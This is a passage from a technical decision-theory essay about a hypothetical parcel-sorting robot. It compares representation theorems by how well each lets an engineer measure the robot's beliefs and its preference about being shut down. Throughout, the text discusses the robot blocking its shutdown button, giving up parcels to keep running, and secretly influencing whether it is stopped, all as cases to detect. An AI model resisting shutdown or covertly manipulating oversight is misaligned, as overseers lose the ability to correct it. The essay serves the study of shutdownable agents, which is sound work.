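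Bets on the button also become possible. The good prize is fourteen sorted parcels and the bad prize is four. For the bet on "not pressed", the robot follows Late start and sorts only ten more parcels if it gets a second hour. For the bet on "pressed", the foreman has to know the supervisor's decision in advance. If she will press the button, he starts the robot on Front-load. Otherwise, he starts it on Late start with an idle second hour. If the robot is indifferent between the two bets, it assigns probability 1/2 to a press.

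But Savage's consequences have to describe everything the agent cares about, so this model suits only a robot that doesn't care whether it is shut down. If the robot does care, the mistake of using this model is hard to notice, because adding a constant *c* to the value of every outcome in which the robot is shut down changes no comparison in model A. The bets still give the right probability and the utilities still count parcels, but the model leaves out *c*.

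The omission matters once the robot can interfere with the button. If interfering loses the robot six parcels and there is a 50% chance that the supervisor will want to press the button, the model predicts that the robot will block it. That is correct for *c* = 0, but as we saw earlier, a robot with *c* = 16 leaves the button alone and one with *c* = 30 presses it.

An engineer can check for this mistake in model B. If the robot blocks the button, follows Front-load and stops sorting at thirteen parcels, it gets thirteen parcels in both states. Press with Front-load also gives thirteen in both states. Savage would count these as one act, so if the robot prefers one to the other, the consequences have to include the running time. This check isn't possible in model A, because the state alone determines how long the robot runs.

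Parcel counts also can't describe a design that works by changing the agent's attitude to how long it operates. Armstrong and O'Rourke's fixed reward, for example, makes D4 and D14 equally good but leaves O30 better than O18. In the coarser model, extra parcels would matter in one state but not the other, which P3 allows only if "pressed" is null. The model can't express POST either, a proposed condition under which an agent has no preference between trajectories (whole courses of operation) of different lengths.

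### Converting consequences into money

Another approach replaces each full consequence with an equally good sum of money. Gaifman and Liu consider this for the omelette example in *Context-Dependent Utilities*. If the cook thinks *k* dollars is as good as a six-egg omelette, his three acts become three gambles for dollars, and he can receive dollars whether the egg is good or rotten.

They object that this equivalence has no clear meaning for someone whose task is to finish an omelette. We could let him throw out all the eggs and choose a gamble instead, but they find this artificial. They also think it defeats the purpose of Savage's system, whose great attraction is that it can evaluate consequences other than money and goods.

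The conversion is even harder to justify for the robot. The modeller would have to assign D14 and O18 each a value in dollars or some other credit. The robot's ranking of the coherent acts in model A can't determine these values, because it doesn't show how much the robot minds being shut down. The modeller would have to guess, and the resulting utilities would reflect that guess.

### Two constant acts are enough

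Gaifman and Liu's solution, in their 2018 paper, keeps the full consequences. They assume only two constant acts, one better than the other, instead of a constant act for every consequence. They argue that this assumption and P1 to P6 are enough to show that the agent ranks all acts with finitely many consequences by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* describe this as "essentially Savage's result".

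The consequences of the two constant acts are the reference outcomes. The construction has four steps:

1. Give the worse reference outcome, *w*, a utility of 0 and the better one, *b*, a utility of 1.
2. Derive the probabilities of events from bets that pay *b* or *w*, as Savage did.
3. For any other consequence *x*, find an event *A*, not null, on which some act yields *x*. Form the act that yields *x* on *A* and *w* elsewhere.
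4. Find an event *B* such that the agent is indifferent between this act and a bet that yields *b* on *B* and *w* elsewhere. Then u(x) × P(A) = P(B), so u(x) = P(B)/P(A).

Savage compared such bets with the constant act for *x*. Here *x* has to occur only on *A*, where it is already possible. This method assigns no utility to a consequence that no act yields on any non-null event, but such a consequence can't affect any choice.

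In model B, Press with Late start yields D3 in both states, and Block with Late start yields O29 in both. Let D3 be the worse reference outcome and O29 the better one, and suppose the bets imply a probability of 0.5 for "supervisor wants to press". To find the utility of D14, we use the foreman's wheel to divide that event into a red part and a blue part.

| Act | Wants to press, red (0.2) | Wants to press, blue (0.3) | Does not want to press (0.5) |
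|---|---|---|---|
| D14 if she wants to press | D14 | D14 | D3 |
| Bet on red | O29 | D3 | D3 |

If the robot is indifferent between these acts, the utility of D14 is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Suppose the same method gives O18 a utility of 0.6, because getting O18 whenever she doesn't want to press is as good as getting O29 on an event with probability 0.3. Then eleven extra parcels are worth 0.4 whether the robot is shut down (from D3 to D14) or keeps running (from O18 to O29). If every parcel counts equally, the gap of 0.2 between D14 and O18 is worth 5.5 parcels. O18 has only four more parcels than D14, so the robot would give up the other 1.5 to keep running.

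This means *c* is −1.5, which we could not have learned from any ranking of the coherent acts in model A. With this value, this robot will block the button if doing so means losing one parcel, since it expects 29 from blocking and 16.25 from leaving the button alone.

The published formulas need two small corrections. The first is to let *B* be any event. Gaifman and Liu look for *B* only inside *A*, which works only if *x* is no better than *b*. O30, for example, is slightly better than O29, so getting O30 whenever the supervisor doesn't want to press is as good as getting O29 on an event with probability 0.518, which is too large to fit inside *A*.

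If the act in step 3 is better than getting *b* for certain, no event is large enough. We then have to shrink *A* until the agent is indifferent between the act and *b*. The utility of *x* is 1 divided by the probability of this smaller event. The published formula also divides by the probability of the original *A*, which makes the utility too high.

### Utilities that depend on where a consequence occurs

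The 2015 version of the theorem, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, uses the same two constant acts but gives a utility to a consequence *on an event*. D14 can therefore have different utilities on different events.

Suppose the supervisor might want to stop the robot to clear a jam or to save power, each with probability 0.25. The robot might consider getting D14 if there is a jam as good as getting O29 on an event with probability 0.125, and getting D14 if the supervisor wants to save power as good as getting O29 on an event with probability 0.075. The utility of D14 is then 0.5 for a jam and 0.3 for saving power. For the two cases together it is 0.4, as before.

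The 2015 version keeps the separate utilities. Gaifman and Liu accept that this breaks a result of Savage's that implies two acts are equally good if they give the same consequences with the same probabilities. The 2018 version gives D14 a single utility, but in this example the construction would produce 0.5, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on which event we used. P1 to P6 allow this if only two consequences have constant acts, because P3 and P4 then constrain the robot's attitude only to those two. The 2018 version therefore also has to assume that the agent values a consequence equally wherever it occurs.

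The 2015 version applies to more agents but predicts less. If we measured the utility of D14 only in states where the supervisor wants to press the button, we couldn't use it to predict whether the robot would press the button itself when she doesn't want to. That prediction requires D14 to have the same utility in both kinds of state.

### Doing without infinite unions

The 2018 paper's other, harder result removes Savage's assumption that the union of an infinite sequence of events is itself an event. Savage thought this requirement odd, since he didn't require probabilities to add up over such sequences, but he saw no other way to complete the proof.

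He used it to divide an event into two equal halves. His method leaves a remainder that shrinks at every step but may never disappear. To remove it, he combined the infinitely many pieces that the method adds to each half.

Gaifman and Liu instead stop after finitely many steps. They divide an event into two nearly equal parts and a small remainder, then keep dividing the parts in the same way until there are enough. They shrink the remainders until their total is tiny compared with any of the parts, and add the remainders to one part. This gives the almost uniform partitions that Savage needed for his probabilities.

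So the foreman doesn't need a wheel that can stop at any point on its rim. He can toss a fair coin as often as necessary and use only events that depend on finitely many tosses. No such event makes up exactly two fifths of "supervisor wants to press", but with ten tosses he can show that the utility of D14 lies between 409/1024 and 410/1024 (about 0.3994 and 0.4004). More tosses narrow the range further, and the utility is the limit. Gaifman and Liu show how to build a model that satisfies P1 to P6 but in which no event has a probability of exactly 1/*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 1.

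### Finding reference outcomes for an agent that can be shut down

Neither version of the theorem applies to model A, which has no reference outcomes because its two states share no consequence.

If an agent cares how long it runs, a reference outcome must include the same running time in every state. So there must be a conceivable option under which the button doesn't affect how long the agent runs. In model B, Block and Press are such options. Combined with the three work plans, they give six constant acts: O29, O19, O17, D13, D9 and D3.

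Savage's stronger assumption is also coherent in model B, because all twelve consequences could occur in both states. The newer theorem still has the advantage there of giving the robot fewer imaginary acts to rank. For instance, the robot doesn't have to consider the constant act for D14, which would require it to press the button without losing a parcel.

The newer theorem matters more when blocking can fail but pressing always works. Some states then guarantee shutdown whatever the robot does, so no O consequence has a coherent constant act and Savage's proof fails. But Press with Late start and Press with Front-load still yield D3 and D13 in every state, so D3 and D13 can serve as reference outcomes. The robot loses all its constant acts only if pressing can fail as well. P6 needs a small change so that it replaces part of an act only with consequences that can occur in the states where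 the act is changed.

On a utility scale with D3 at 0 and D13 at 1, the robot that would give up one and a half parcels to keep running assigns O29 a utility of 2.75. An engineer can measure how strongly the robot prefers to keep running even if the robot cannot reliably prevent shutdown, as long as it can reliably cause shutdown.

The foreman could also provide reference outcomes without letting the robot touch the button, by offering a half-hour shift that ends before the supervisor can press it. "Half an hour with no parcels" and "half an hour with five parcels" can then occur whatever she does later. This changes model A in one respect, since the state alone no longer determines how long the robot runs. Choosing the short shift also lets the robot control when it stops, so the test isn't entirely separate from the behaviour it measures.

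A robot that wants to respect the supervisor's wishes is harder to measure. The engineer must split O29 according to whether the supervisor objects, and Block with Late start is then no longer a constant act. If the robot also minds shutting itself down when the supervisor wants it to continue, the engineer must split D3 and D13 as well, and may have no reference outcomes left in model B.

If the designer has programmed the robot's utilities for consequences, the engineer may only need to find out its probabilities. Cassese's theorem suits this case if the robot has two constant acts. The theorem's main condition, coherence, requires that if one weighted mixture of acts has at least as high an average utility as another in every state, the agent values the first at least as highly as the second.

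Suppose the designer has programmed the robot to value only parcels. A mixture of 40% Late start and 60% Front-load averages 10 parcels if the supervisor wants to press and 22.8 if she doesn't. Steady gives 10 and 20, so 0.4 times the value of Late start plus 0.6 times the value of Front-load must be at least the value of Steady. If the robot's values for acts break this rule, they can't be expected values of the programmed utilities under any probability.

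### When the reference outcomes change in value

The probabilities from step 2 are correct only if the gap in value between the reference outcomes is the same in every state. Savage's theorem has a similar weakness. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probability in Savage's theorem is unique only under the implicit assumption that constant acts have constant utility.

Let *p* be the robot's real probability that the supervisor wants to press. Let *g*₁ be the gap in utility between the two reference outcomes if she does, and *g*₂ the gap if she doesn't. The bets then yield

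derived probability = p·g₁ / (p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₂).

This equals *p* only if the gaps are equal, leaving aside cases where the robot is certain.

Suppose *p* is 1/2 and the robot values only parcels, except that running against the supervisor's wishes is as bad for it as losing thirteen parcels. If a modeller overlooks this exception and uses O29 and D3 as reference outcomes, the gap between them is 13 when the supervisor wants to press and 26 when she doesn't, so the derived probability is 1/3. With D13 and D3, the gap is 10 in both states and the derived probability is 1/2.

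This disagreement violates P4, which requires that the stakes not affect which event the robot would rather bet on. An engineer with several pairs of reference outcomes should therefore try more than one pair.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) uses exchange rates to make a similar point, following a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose one unit of a second currency is worth one unit of the first if some event occurs, and two units if it doesn't. Someone indifferent between betting on the event and against it for prizes in the first currency seems to give it a probability of 1/2. If the prizes are in the second currency, the same person seems to give it 1/3, because a prize is worth twice as much when the event doesn't occur. The derived probability depends on which currency we treat as having a constant value.

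Varying the stakes won't reveal a distortion that affects all of them equally. Tsakas describes such a distortion, a rescaling of utilities and probabilities, and Baccelli points out that tests of P3 and P4 can't detect it.

Model B separates the two robots that had identical scores in model A, which gave a press probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. O29 and D3 can now occur in both states, so bets with these stakes yield a probability of 0.5 for the first robot and 0.9 for the second. But a third robot might think there is a 50% chance that the supervisor wants to press, and care nine times as much about every difference between consequences when she does. It would rank every act in model B as the 0.9 robot does.

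To infer a probability from the bets, the engineer must therefore assume that the supervisor's wishes don't affect how much anything matters to the robot. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that cares only about running time and parcels, but not for one that cares about obeying her.

Drèze and Rustichini, whom Baccelli quotes, held that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only if the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disputes this, and argues that the problem is less severe for agents that don't maximise expected utility. For the parcel robot, influencing the state would mean changing the supervisor's mind about stopping it. An engineer might learn something about the robot's beliefs from how hard it tried, but the supervisor's wish would then depend on what the robot did and could no longer be part of the state.

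## Ranking something other than functions from states to consequences

When a model has no reference outcomes, like model A, the modeller can change what the robot ranks. The robot could rank prospects with different chances of shutdown, acts defined on only some of the states, or propositions such as "the robot shuts down with 14 parcels sorted".

### A separate list of consequences for each state

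Savage used a single list of consequences for all states. Hammond objected in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) that this makes no sense when there is a risk of death or serious injury. His later paper, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), gives each state its own list. An act then assigns to each state a lottery, with known probabilities, over the consequences on that state's list, so all such acts are coherent. In model A, for example, an act might give D4 or D14 on the toss of a fair coin if the supervisor presses the button, and O20 if she doesn't.

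Hammond asks what an agent's preferences must be like if it is to avoid consequences that it could have predicted it would regret. He borrows an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 adds a radio because the extra $93.85 seems trifling, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such mistakes in every finite sequence of decisions exactly when its preferences meet three conditions:

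- they are complete and transitive;
- mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better (independence);
- an improvement in any state improves the whole act (a strict sure-thing principle, which rules out null states).

If the preferences are also continuous, and the agent strictly ranks at least three consequences in each state, we can give every consequence a score in its own state. The value of an act is the sum, over the states, of the average score of its lotteries. The robot has just enough consequences, since it prefers D14 to D10 to D4 and O30 to O20 to O18. Unlike in Debreu's and Wakker's theorems, it no longer needs a third state or very small parcels, because lotteries fill the gaps between whole parcels.

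As in those theorems, the scores do not determine the robot's probability for a press or the constant *c*, the extra value the robot attaches to being shut down.

To get probabilities, Hammond adds a condition called generalised state independence. It requires a single ranking of lotteries over the consequences from every state that agrees with the agent's preferences within each state. When the lists overlap, this condition can restrict the utilities considerably. In model A they don't overlap, so many such rankings exist. The 0.5 robot's utilities give one and the 0.9 robot's give another, although both robots have the same scores. The probability is therefore unique only once we know how the robot itself ranks lotteries that mix D and O consequences.

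### Paying for a lower chance of shutdown

Hammond's 1997 approach uses decision trees with hypothetical probabilities for the states, and lets the agent make hypothetical choices among those probabilities. The foreman can make such a choice real. Suppose he agrees to press the button if and only if he draws a black ball from an urn. The robot will follow Late start, but it can choose between an urn with 60% black balls and one with 10%. If it chooses the 60% urn, the foreman adds *k* parcels to its total, whichever ball he draws.

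For a robot that values every parcel at 1, the two options are worth

0.6 × (4 + c) + 0.4 × 30 + k = 14.4 + 0.6c + k,

0.1 × (4 + c) + 0.9 × 30 = 27.4 + 0.1c.

If the robot is indifferent between them, then *c* = 26 − 2*k*. A robot that will give up a bonus of 13 parcels, but no more, for the lower chance of shutdown has *c* = 0. One that will give up only 5 has *c* = 16. A robot with *c* = 30 prefers the first urn even without a bonus, and would still choose it if that meant losing nearly two parcels. These are the three robots that couldn't be distinguished using the coherent acts of model A.

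Known chances also show whether a parcel is worth the same to a robot with and without shutdown. If a draw from equal numbers of black and white balls decides whether the button is pressed, the 0.5 robot would give up one parcel in the no-shutdown case for one extra parcel in the shutdown case. The 0.9 robot would demand nine extra parcels. When the press depends on the supervisor, both robots trade one for one. The 0.9 robot's change from nine to one shows that it considers a press by the supervisor nine times as likely as no press, which is its real belief.

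The robot must believe what the foreman says about the urn, and must not care whether the urn or the supervisor determines if it is shut down. A robot that values obedience might accept a shutdown that the supervisor wants but object to one that depends on a ball drawn from an urn. The bonus would then measure the robot's attitude to being shut down by lottery. The robot might also refuse to choose an urn if it regards the choice as a way of interfering with the button.

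### Hidden influence on the button

Drèze studied agents that can influence the state without the observer noticing. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a householder becomes careless about fire once the house is insured. Under an axiom of Anscombe and Aumann's theory, the agent is indifferent to whether a random device selects one of two acts before or after the agent learns the true state. Drèze's 1987 article, *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, weakens this axiom by allowing the agent to prefer the earlier selection but not the later one.

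To see why, suppose the robot can secretly set the chance of a press anywhere from 25% to 75% without losing anything. Let *c* be 16, so that D4 and O20 are equally good, and give the robot a contract for those two consequences. A fair coin decides whether the robot gets a bonus of ten parcels for being shut down or for continuing to run. If the foreman tosses the coin before the robot sets the chance, the robot can make the outcome that earns the bonus 75% likely and expect a bonus of 7.5 parcels. If he tosses it after the supervisor has acted, the robot can expect only 5, whatever it does. A robot without influence would expect 5 in either case.

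Drèze and Rustichini, in a survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, represent such an agent by a set of probability functions instead of one. The agent values each act at the highest expected utility it can reach with any function in the set:

V(f) = max over P in the set of Σ P(s) × u(f(s), s).

An engineer can use this to find *c* without observing how the robot influences the button. The engineer offers the robot contracts that give D*x* if there is a press and O*y* otherwise. When *x* + 16 is greater than *y*, the robot raises the chance of a press to 75%, so it values one extra parcel in the event of a press as much as three extra parcels in the event of no press. When *x* + 16 is less than *y*, it lowers the chance to 25%, and the rate of exchange is a third instead of three. With *x* at 4, the rate changes when *y* passes 20, so *c* is 20 − 4 = 16. If the value of *y* at which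 the rate changes rises by one parcel whenever *x* does, an extra parcel received is worth the same with or without a press, and the engineer can calculate the 75% and 25% chances from the two rates.

Influence also blocks the rescaling that makes the 0.5 and 0.9 robots indistinguishable. Suppose we multiply the probability of a press by *k*₁ and of no press by *k*₂, and divide the utilities to match. The new probabilities must still add up to 1 at both ends of the robot's range:

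0.25k₁ + 0.75k₂ = 1 and 0.75k₁ + 0.25k₂ = 1.

The only solution is k₁ = k₂ = 1, so no other belief fits.

With more states, the agent may need more varied influence for its belief to be unique. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives an example with three states in which the first and third always have the same probability. In a version for the robot, the supervisor might press the button to clear a jam, leave it alone, or press it to save power, and the robot's signals always make the two kinds of press equally likely. Multiplying the probability of one kind of press by 1/2 and the other by 3/2 leaves the total at 1, so the belief is not unique, even though the robot can influence every state. The correct condition is that the agent can bring about as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states. Drèze and Rustichini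 had mistakenly claimed that influence over every state is enough.

Hidden influence can also lead the robot to violate the sure-thing principle, P2. Suppose the foreman's wheel, which the robot can't influence, is equally likely to stop on red or blue. On red, contract *f* pays a bonus for a press and contract *g* pays the same bonus for no press. On blue, the two contracts agree. If both pay for a press on blue, the robot prefers *f*, because it can increase its chance of a bonus on both colours by encouraging a press. If both pay for no press on blue, it prefers *g*, because it can do the same by discouraging a press. P2 forbids this reversal. Baccelli, who gives a similar example about a manager and her employee's promotion, also shows that optimism can produce the same pattern. A robot that has no influence but always assumes the most favourable of several probabilities would choose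 the same contracts, so an engineer who saw these choices could not conclude that the robot was tampering with the button.

Baccelli has a further objection to using influence to identify beliefs. The engineer learns that the robot can make a press 25% or 75% likely, but not how likely the robot thinks a press is if nobody interferes. An engineer using the robot's forecast to plan the supervisor's day would want that last probability. The method also doesn't help with the original robot, which has no influence over the button.

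Drèze's and Baccelli's accounts assume that the agent can influence events without sacrificing anything. Karni's allows actions that require a sacrifice but requires the observer to see them. It therefore better fits a robot that gives up a parcel to push a pallet against a door.

### Learning the belief from a doubtful note

Tsakas's method can find an agent's belief without requiring influence or prizes of equal value in every state. In his example of the woman with the paralysed husband, the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. The observer can therefore use bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and if he doesn't. These two probabilities and the known 50% determine how likely she thinks he is to recover on the placebo, which is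 her original belief.

Evidence of doubtful reliability can replace the drug. Suppose the foreman shows the robot a note predicting that the supervisor will not press the button, and says there is a 50% chance that the writer was guessing at random. Let *a* be the robot's probability that the note is a guess, given a press, and *b* the same probability given no press. If *r* is its overall probability for a press after seeing the note, then

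a × r + b × (1 − r) = 1/2, so r = (1/2 − b)/(a − b).

The probability of a press given that the note is a guess is 2*ar*. This is also the probability the robot assigned to a press before it saw the note, since a guess carries no information.

Suppose both our robots think that a genuine note should reduce the odds of a press to a third of what they were.

| | The 0.5 robot | The 0.9 robot |
|---|---|---|
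| Chance of a guess, given a press (*a*) | 2/3 | 6/11 |
| Chance of a guess, given no press (*b*) | 2/5 | 2/7 |
| Overall chance of a press (*r*) | 0.375 | 0.825 |
| Original belief (2*ar*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

All the necessary bets are coherent in model A. To find *a*, the engineer compares a bet on the note with a bet on the foreman's wheel. Both bets use D14 and D4 as stakes and have the same O consequence if there is no press. To find *b*, the engineer uses O30 and O18 as stakes. Nobody has to compare a D consequence with an O consequence, because the known 50% connects the two sides.

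The method assumes that the robot accepts the 50% and doesn't care who wrote the note once it knows whether she pressed the button. Tsakas argues that this is easier to defend than state-independent utility, because the observer can choose the evidence to suit the case. But the method doesn't reveal *c*, which coherent acts don't determine even when we know the probability of a press.

### Acts that cover only some of the states

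In 1971 the mathematical psychologists R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz proposed a theory of conditional expected utility. In this theory, an agent ranks acts that are each defined only on some event, which need not include all the states. The robot can rank "D14, given a press" against "O20, given no press", although neither act is defined for the other case. Model A has three such acts for "pressed", three for "not pressed", and the nine coherent acts that cover both.

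The ranking must be complete and transitive. If two acts on non-overlapping events are equally good, joining them must produce an act that is exactly as good as each of them. Replacing one part of a joined act with something better on the same event must improve the whole. With further conditions, this gives a utility for conditional acts and a probability for events such that

U(f joined to g) = P(A given A or B) × U(f) + P(B given A or B) × U(g),

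where *f* covers event *A* and *g* covers event *B*. The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

Late start joins D4, given a press, to O30, given no press. If we know the utilities of all three on one scale, the probability of a press is

p = (U(O30) − U(Late start)) / (U(O30) − U(D4)).

This is (30 − 17)/(30 − 4) = 1/2 for the 0.5 robot and (150 − 17)/(150 − 20/9) = 9/10 for the 0.9 robot. The constant *c* is no longer free either, because the robot compares D and O consequences directly.

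The theory needs no constant acts, but it requires a large collection of conditional acts. Anyone who can rank an act on an event must also be able to rank the part of it that covers any smaller, non-null event, and the result of joining any two acts on non-overlapping events. In model A these operations never produce a contradiction, but they require the robot to rank "D14 if pressed, O30 if not", an act it could carry out only with foresight.

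A more serious difficulty is that the theory requires every act on one event to have an equally good counterpart on every other non-null event. Without such matches, the engineer can't put the D and O consequences on one scale. For a robot with *c* = 0, the best D consequence, D14, is worse than the worst O consequence, O18, so there are no matches. Gambles between D4 and D14 don't help, since their values also lie between 4 and 14. With *c* = 16, the D consequences range from 20 to 30 and the O consequences from 18 to 30, so the ranges mostly overlap, but O18 still has no match. The theory therefore fits worst when the robot's preference about being shut down is strongest. A wider range of parcel counts could provide the missing matches.

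It is also unclear what choice a comparison between two conditional acts represents. Drèze and Rustichini (1995), in *Moral Hazard and Conditional Preferences*, describe the theory as letting agents choose which event will occur, and treat it as a special case of moral hazard. On that reading, ranking D14 given a press above O20 given no press means choosing to bring about the press. A robot that can press or block the button can make roughly that choice. The original robot can't, so an engineer would have to ask it which of the two it would choose if it could.

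### Ranking propositions

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, from the 1960s, ranks propositions. "Shut down with 14 sorted" and "ran on with 20 sorted" are both propositions, and the robot can prefer one to the other without imagining that either holds in every state. Propositions about the supervisor, the parcels and the robot's own plans all belong to one collection, along with every combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not".

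The theory assigns each proposition a probability and a desirability. If *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of "*X* or *Y*" is thus an average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Under the corresponding preference axiom, Averaging, an agent that prefers *X* to *Y* ranks "*X* or *Y*" strictly between them, and if the two are equally good, "*X* or *Y*" is as good as each. In an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, someone who prefers one Los Angeles museum to another should rank "one or the other" between the two.

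The other main axiom, Impartiality, lets us compare probabilities. Suppose *X* and *Y* are equally good and cannot both be true, and a third proposition *Z* excludes both and is better or worse than they are. If "*X* or *Z*" is exactly as good as "*Y* or *Z*", then *X* and *Y* must be equally probable, because adding *Z* shifts both averages by the same amount. Impartiality requires that every other suitable *Z* give the same result.

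For the robot with *c* = 16, "shut down with 14 sorted" and "ran on with 30 sorted" both have a desirability of 30, and "shut down with 4 sorted" has a desirability of 20. If the robot prefers "ran on with 30, or shut down with 4" to "shut down with 14, or shut down with 4", it considers "ran on with 30" more probable than "shut down with 14". This comparison wasn't possible with Savage's method in model A, because the method required the same prize on both sides of the shutdown boundary.

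The theory also requires continuity and a collection of propositions in which every possibility divides into more specific ones. The foreman's wheel could provide these divisions. Suppose that *c* = 0 and that the robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to a press and 1/3 to each of its three plans. Each of the six consequences then has a probability of 1/6. Late start is equivalent to "D4 or O30". Its desirability is 17, compared with 16 for Front-load and 15 for Steady.

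The robot needs probabilities for its own plans here, and these affect the desirability of shutdown. If the plans are equally likely, "shut down" has a desirability of (4 + 10 + 14)/3, or about 9.3. If the robot becomes 80% confident that it will choose Late start and gives each of the others 10%, the desirability of "shut down" falls to 5.6, because the robot will now probably have only four parcels when it stops. The desirability of Late start stays at 17. Philosophers disagree about whether probabilities for one's own acts make sense. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cite Isaac Levi, who argued that they don't, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who held that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

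In return, "the supervisor presses the button" can be a proposition even when the robot can influence her. Its probability is zero given that the robot successfully blocks the button and higher given that the robot doesn't, so the modeller can't make the dominance mistake described earlier. But the theory leaves open how to choose. Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the highest desirability, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the option would bring about. Suppose the supervisor stops robots whose overnight logs show a fault, and faulty robots tend to choose Late start. Choosing Late start is then evidence of a press in the coming hour, but doesn't cause one. This evidence counts against Late start in evidential decision theory but not in causal decision theory.

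### Why the probability is not unique

A Jeffrey–Bolker agent's preferences generally fit more than one probability function. Let *m* be the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true, which is 16 for this robot. For a suitable number λ, we can replace *P* and *U* with

P′(X) = P(X) × [1 + λ(U(X) − m)],

U′(X) = m + (U(X) − m) / [1 + λ(U(X) − m)].

The new functions obey the same averaging formula and rank every proposition in the same order. The table uses λ = 0.03.

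| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 0.167 | 4 | 0.107 | −2.8 |
| D10 | 0.167 | 10 | 0.137 | 8.7 |
| D14 | 0.167 | 14 | 0.157 | 13.9 |
| O18 | 0.167 | 18 | 0.177 | 17.9 |
| O20 | 0.167 | 20 | 0.187 | 19.6 |
| O30 | 0.167 | 30 | 0.237 | 25.9 |
| Shut down | 0.5 | 9.3 | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| Late start | 0.333 | 17 | 0.343 | 17.0 |

The probability of shutdown has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, but the robot's preferences are the same. A press is as likely as no press in only one of the two versions. Other values of λ give any probability of shutdown between about 0.22 and 0.74. Equally good propositions keep the same relative probability because their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so impartiality gives a definite answer only for them.

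The discussion below *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two ways to restore uniqueness. One is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower bound. The expression in square brackets must always be positive, but a negative λ would make it negative for sufficiently good propositions, and a positive λ would do the same for sufficiently bad ones, so λ must be 0. The parcel robot doesn't meet this condition, since every proposition it ranks has a desirability between 4 and 30.

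The alternative is to take some judgements of comparative probability as given, in addition to preferences. If the robot judges that a press is exactly as likely as no press, λ must be zero in this example, and the probability is unique. But an engineer would have to get this judgement from something other than the robot's preferences, such as its reports or its internal workings. If the designer programmed in both probabilities and desirabilities, nobody needs to recover them. As a commenter on the post points out, we can then start from the averaging formula and the rules of probability, without Bolker's representation theorem.

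### What the robot is certain it will not do

Suppose the robot can block the button but is certain that it won't. It then gives "I block the button and run on with 29 sorted" a probability of zero. The averaging formula can't assign this proposition a desirability, because that would require dividing zero by zero. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory leaves such propositions out of the ranking.

This omission removes more than contradictions. In model B, Block with Late start is coherent, and the robot could carry it out. Block with Late start would have a desirability of 29 if the robot gave it even one chance in a thousand, compared with 17 for Late start alone. Two robots could therefore agree about everything they consider possible, even though only one of them would favour resistance if it came to consider resistance possible. If an engineer finds no preference for resisting, the reason may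 be only that the robot doesn't expect to resist.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a 2025 post, defends the omission. It proposes that a theory of decision should be rich, including every proposition the agent can entertain, even those about itself, and austere, including only what the agent considers possible. Savage's theory isn't rich because it gives the agent no probabilities for its own acts, and the Bolker objection shows that it isn't austere. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory satisfies both requirements by putting the agent's acts among the propositions and dropping any proposition with zero probability.

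A commenter asked how austerity fits with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. The reply was that a strict version of austerity does rule out some of them, and that this is an advantage. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and afterwards learns what was in both. The useful content of "I should have gone into the other room" may be a lesson about which room to choose next time, although it looks like a claim about the past. According to the reply, some counterfactuals can't be reinterpreted in this way.

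The reinterpretation works well for the robot's ordinary plans. If the supervisor stops the robot with four parcels sorted, "I should have followed Front-load" can be a lesson for tomorrow. But "I would have sorted 29 if I had blocked the button" can't be a lesson for a robot that is equally certain it won't block the button tomorrow. The engineer still needs to know what the robot would prefer if that certainty disappeared, for example after a software update. To find out within this theory, the engineer must study a version of the robot that gives resistance a positive probability. In model B, by contrast, Savage's theory ranks Block with Late start whether or not the robot expects to choose it.

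| What the robot ranks | What the theory demands | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries within each state | Independence, a strict sure-thing principle, and three strictly ranked consequences in each state | Scores on a common scale | The probability of a press, and *c* |
| Lotteries across the shutdown boundary as well | Belief in the stated chances, and no concern about what decides the press | The probability of a press, and *c* | Any special attitude to being stopped by the supervisor |
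| Contracts, with hidden influence on the press | Free influence, with as many independent probability functions as states | The chances the robot can bring about, and *c* | The chance of a press if nobody interferes |
| Bets on a note of doubtful reliability | A known chance that the note is a guess, and no stake in who wrote it | The probability of a press | *c* |
| Acts on part of the states | Free joining and cutting of acts, and equally good acts on every non-null event | The probability of a press, and *c* | Which choices the comparisons describe |
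| Propositions | Endless divisibility, and probabilities for the robot's own acts | Which shutdown outcomes are as good as which running outcomes | The probability of a press, unless desirability is unbounded or there are separate probability judgements; anything the robot is certain will not happen |

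## Checking published theorems and proposals for shutdownable agents

Theorems about agents usually contain phrases such as "for all options" or "for any two lotteries". Missing acts damage such a theorem only if its proof uses an option that could not occur. Four questions help to find out:

1. What does the agent rank? It could be functions from states to consequences, lotteries, trajectories or something else.
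2. Which of these objects must exist, and which must the agent be able to compare?
3. Does any of them contradict itself, or a state in which it is supposed to occur?
4. Which conclusion depends on the contradictory ones?

The proof of Savage's theorem requires the robot in model A to rank all 36 functions from states to consequences. Of these, 27 assign at least one state a consequence that contradicts it. Without those 27, the proof yields neither a probability for the press nor a single utility scale for both running times. Recent work on shutdown gives different answers.

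### Thornley's First Theorem

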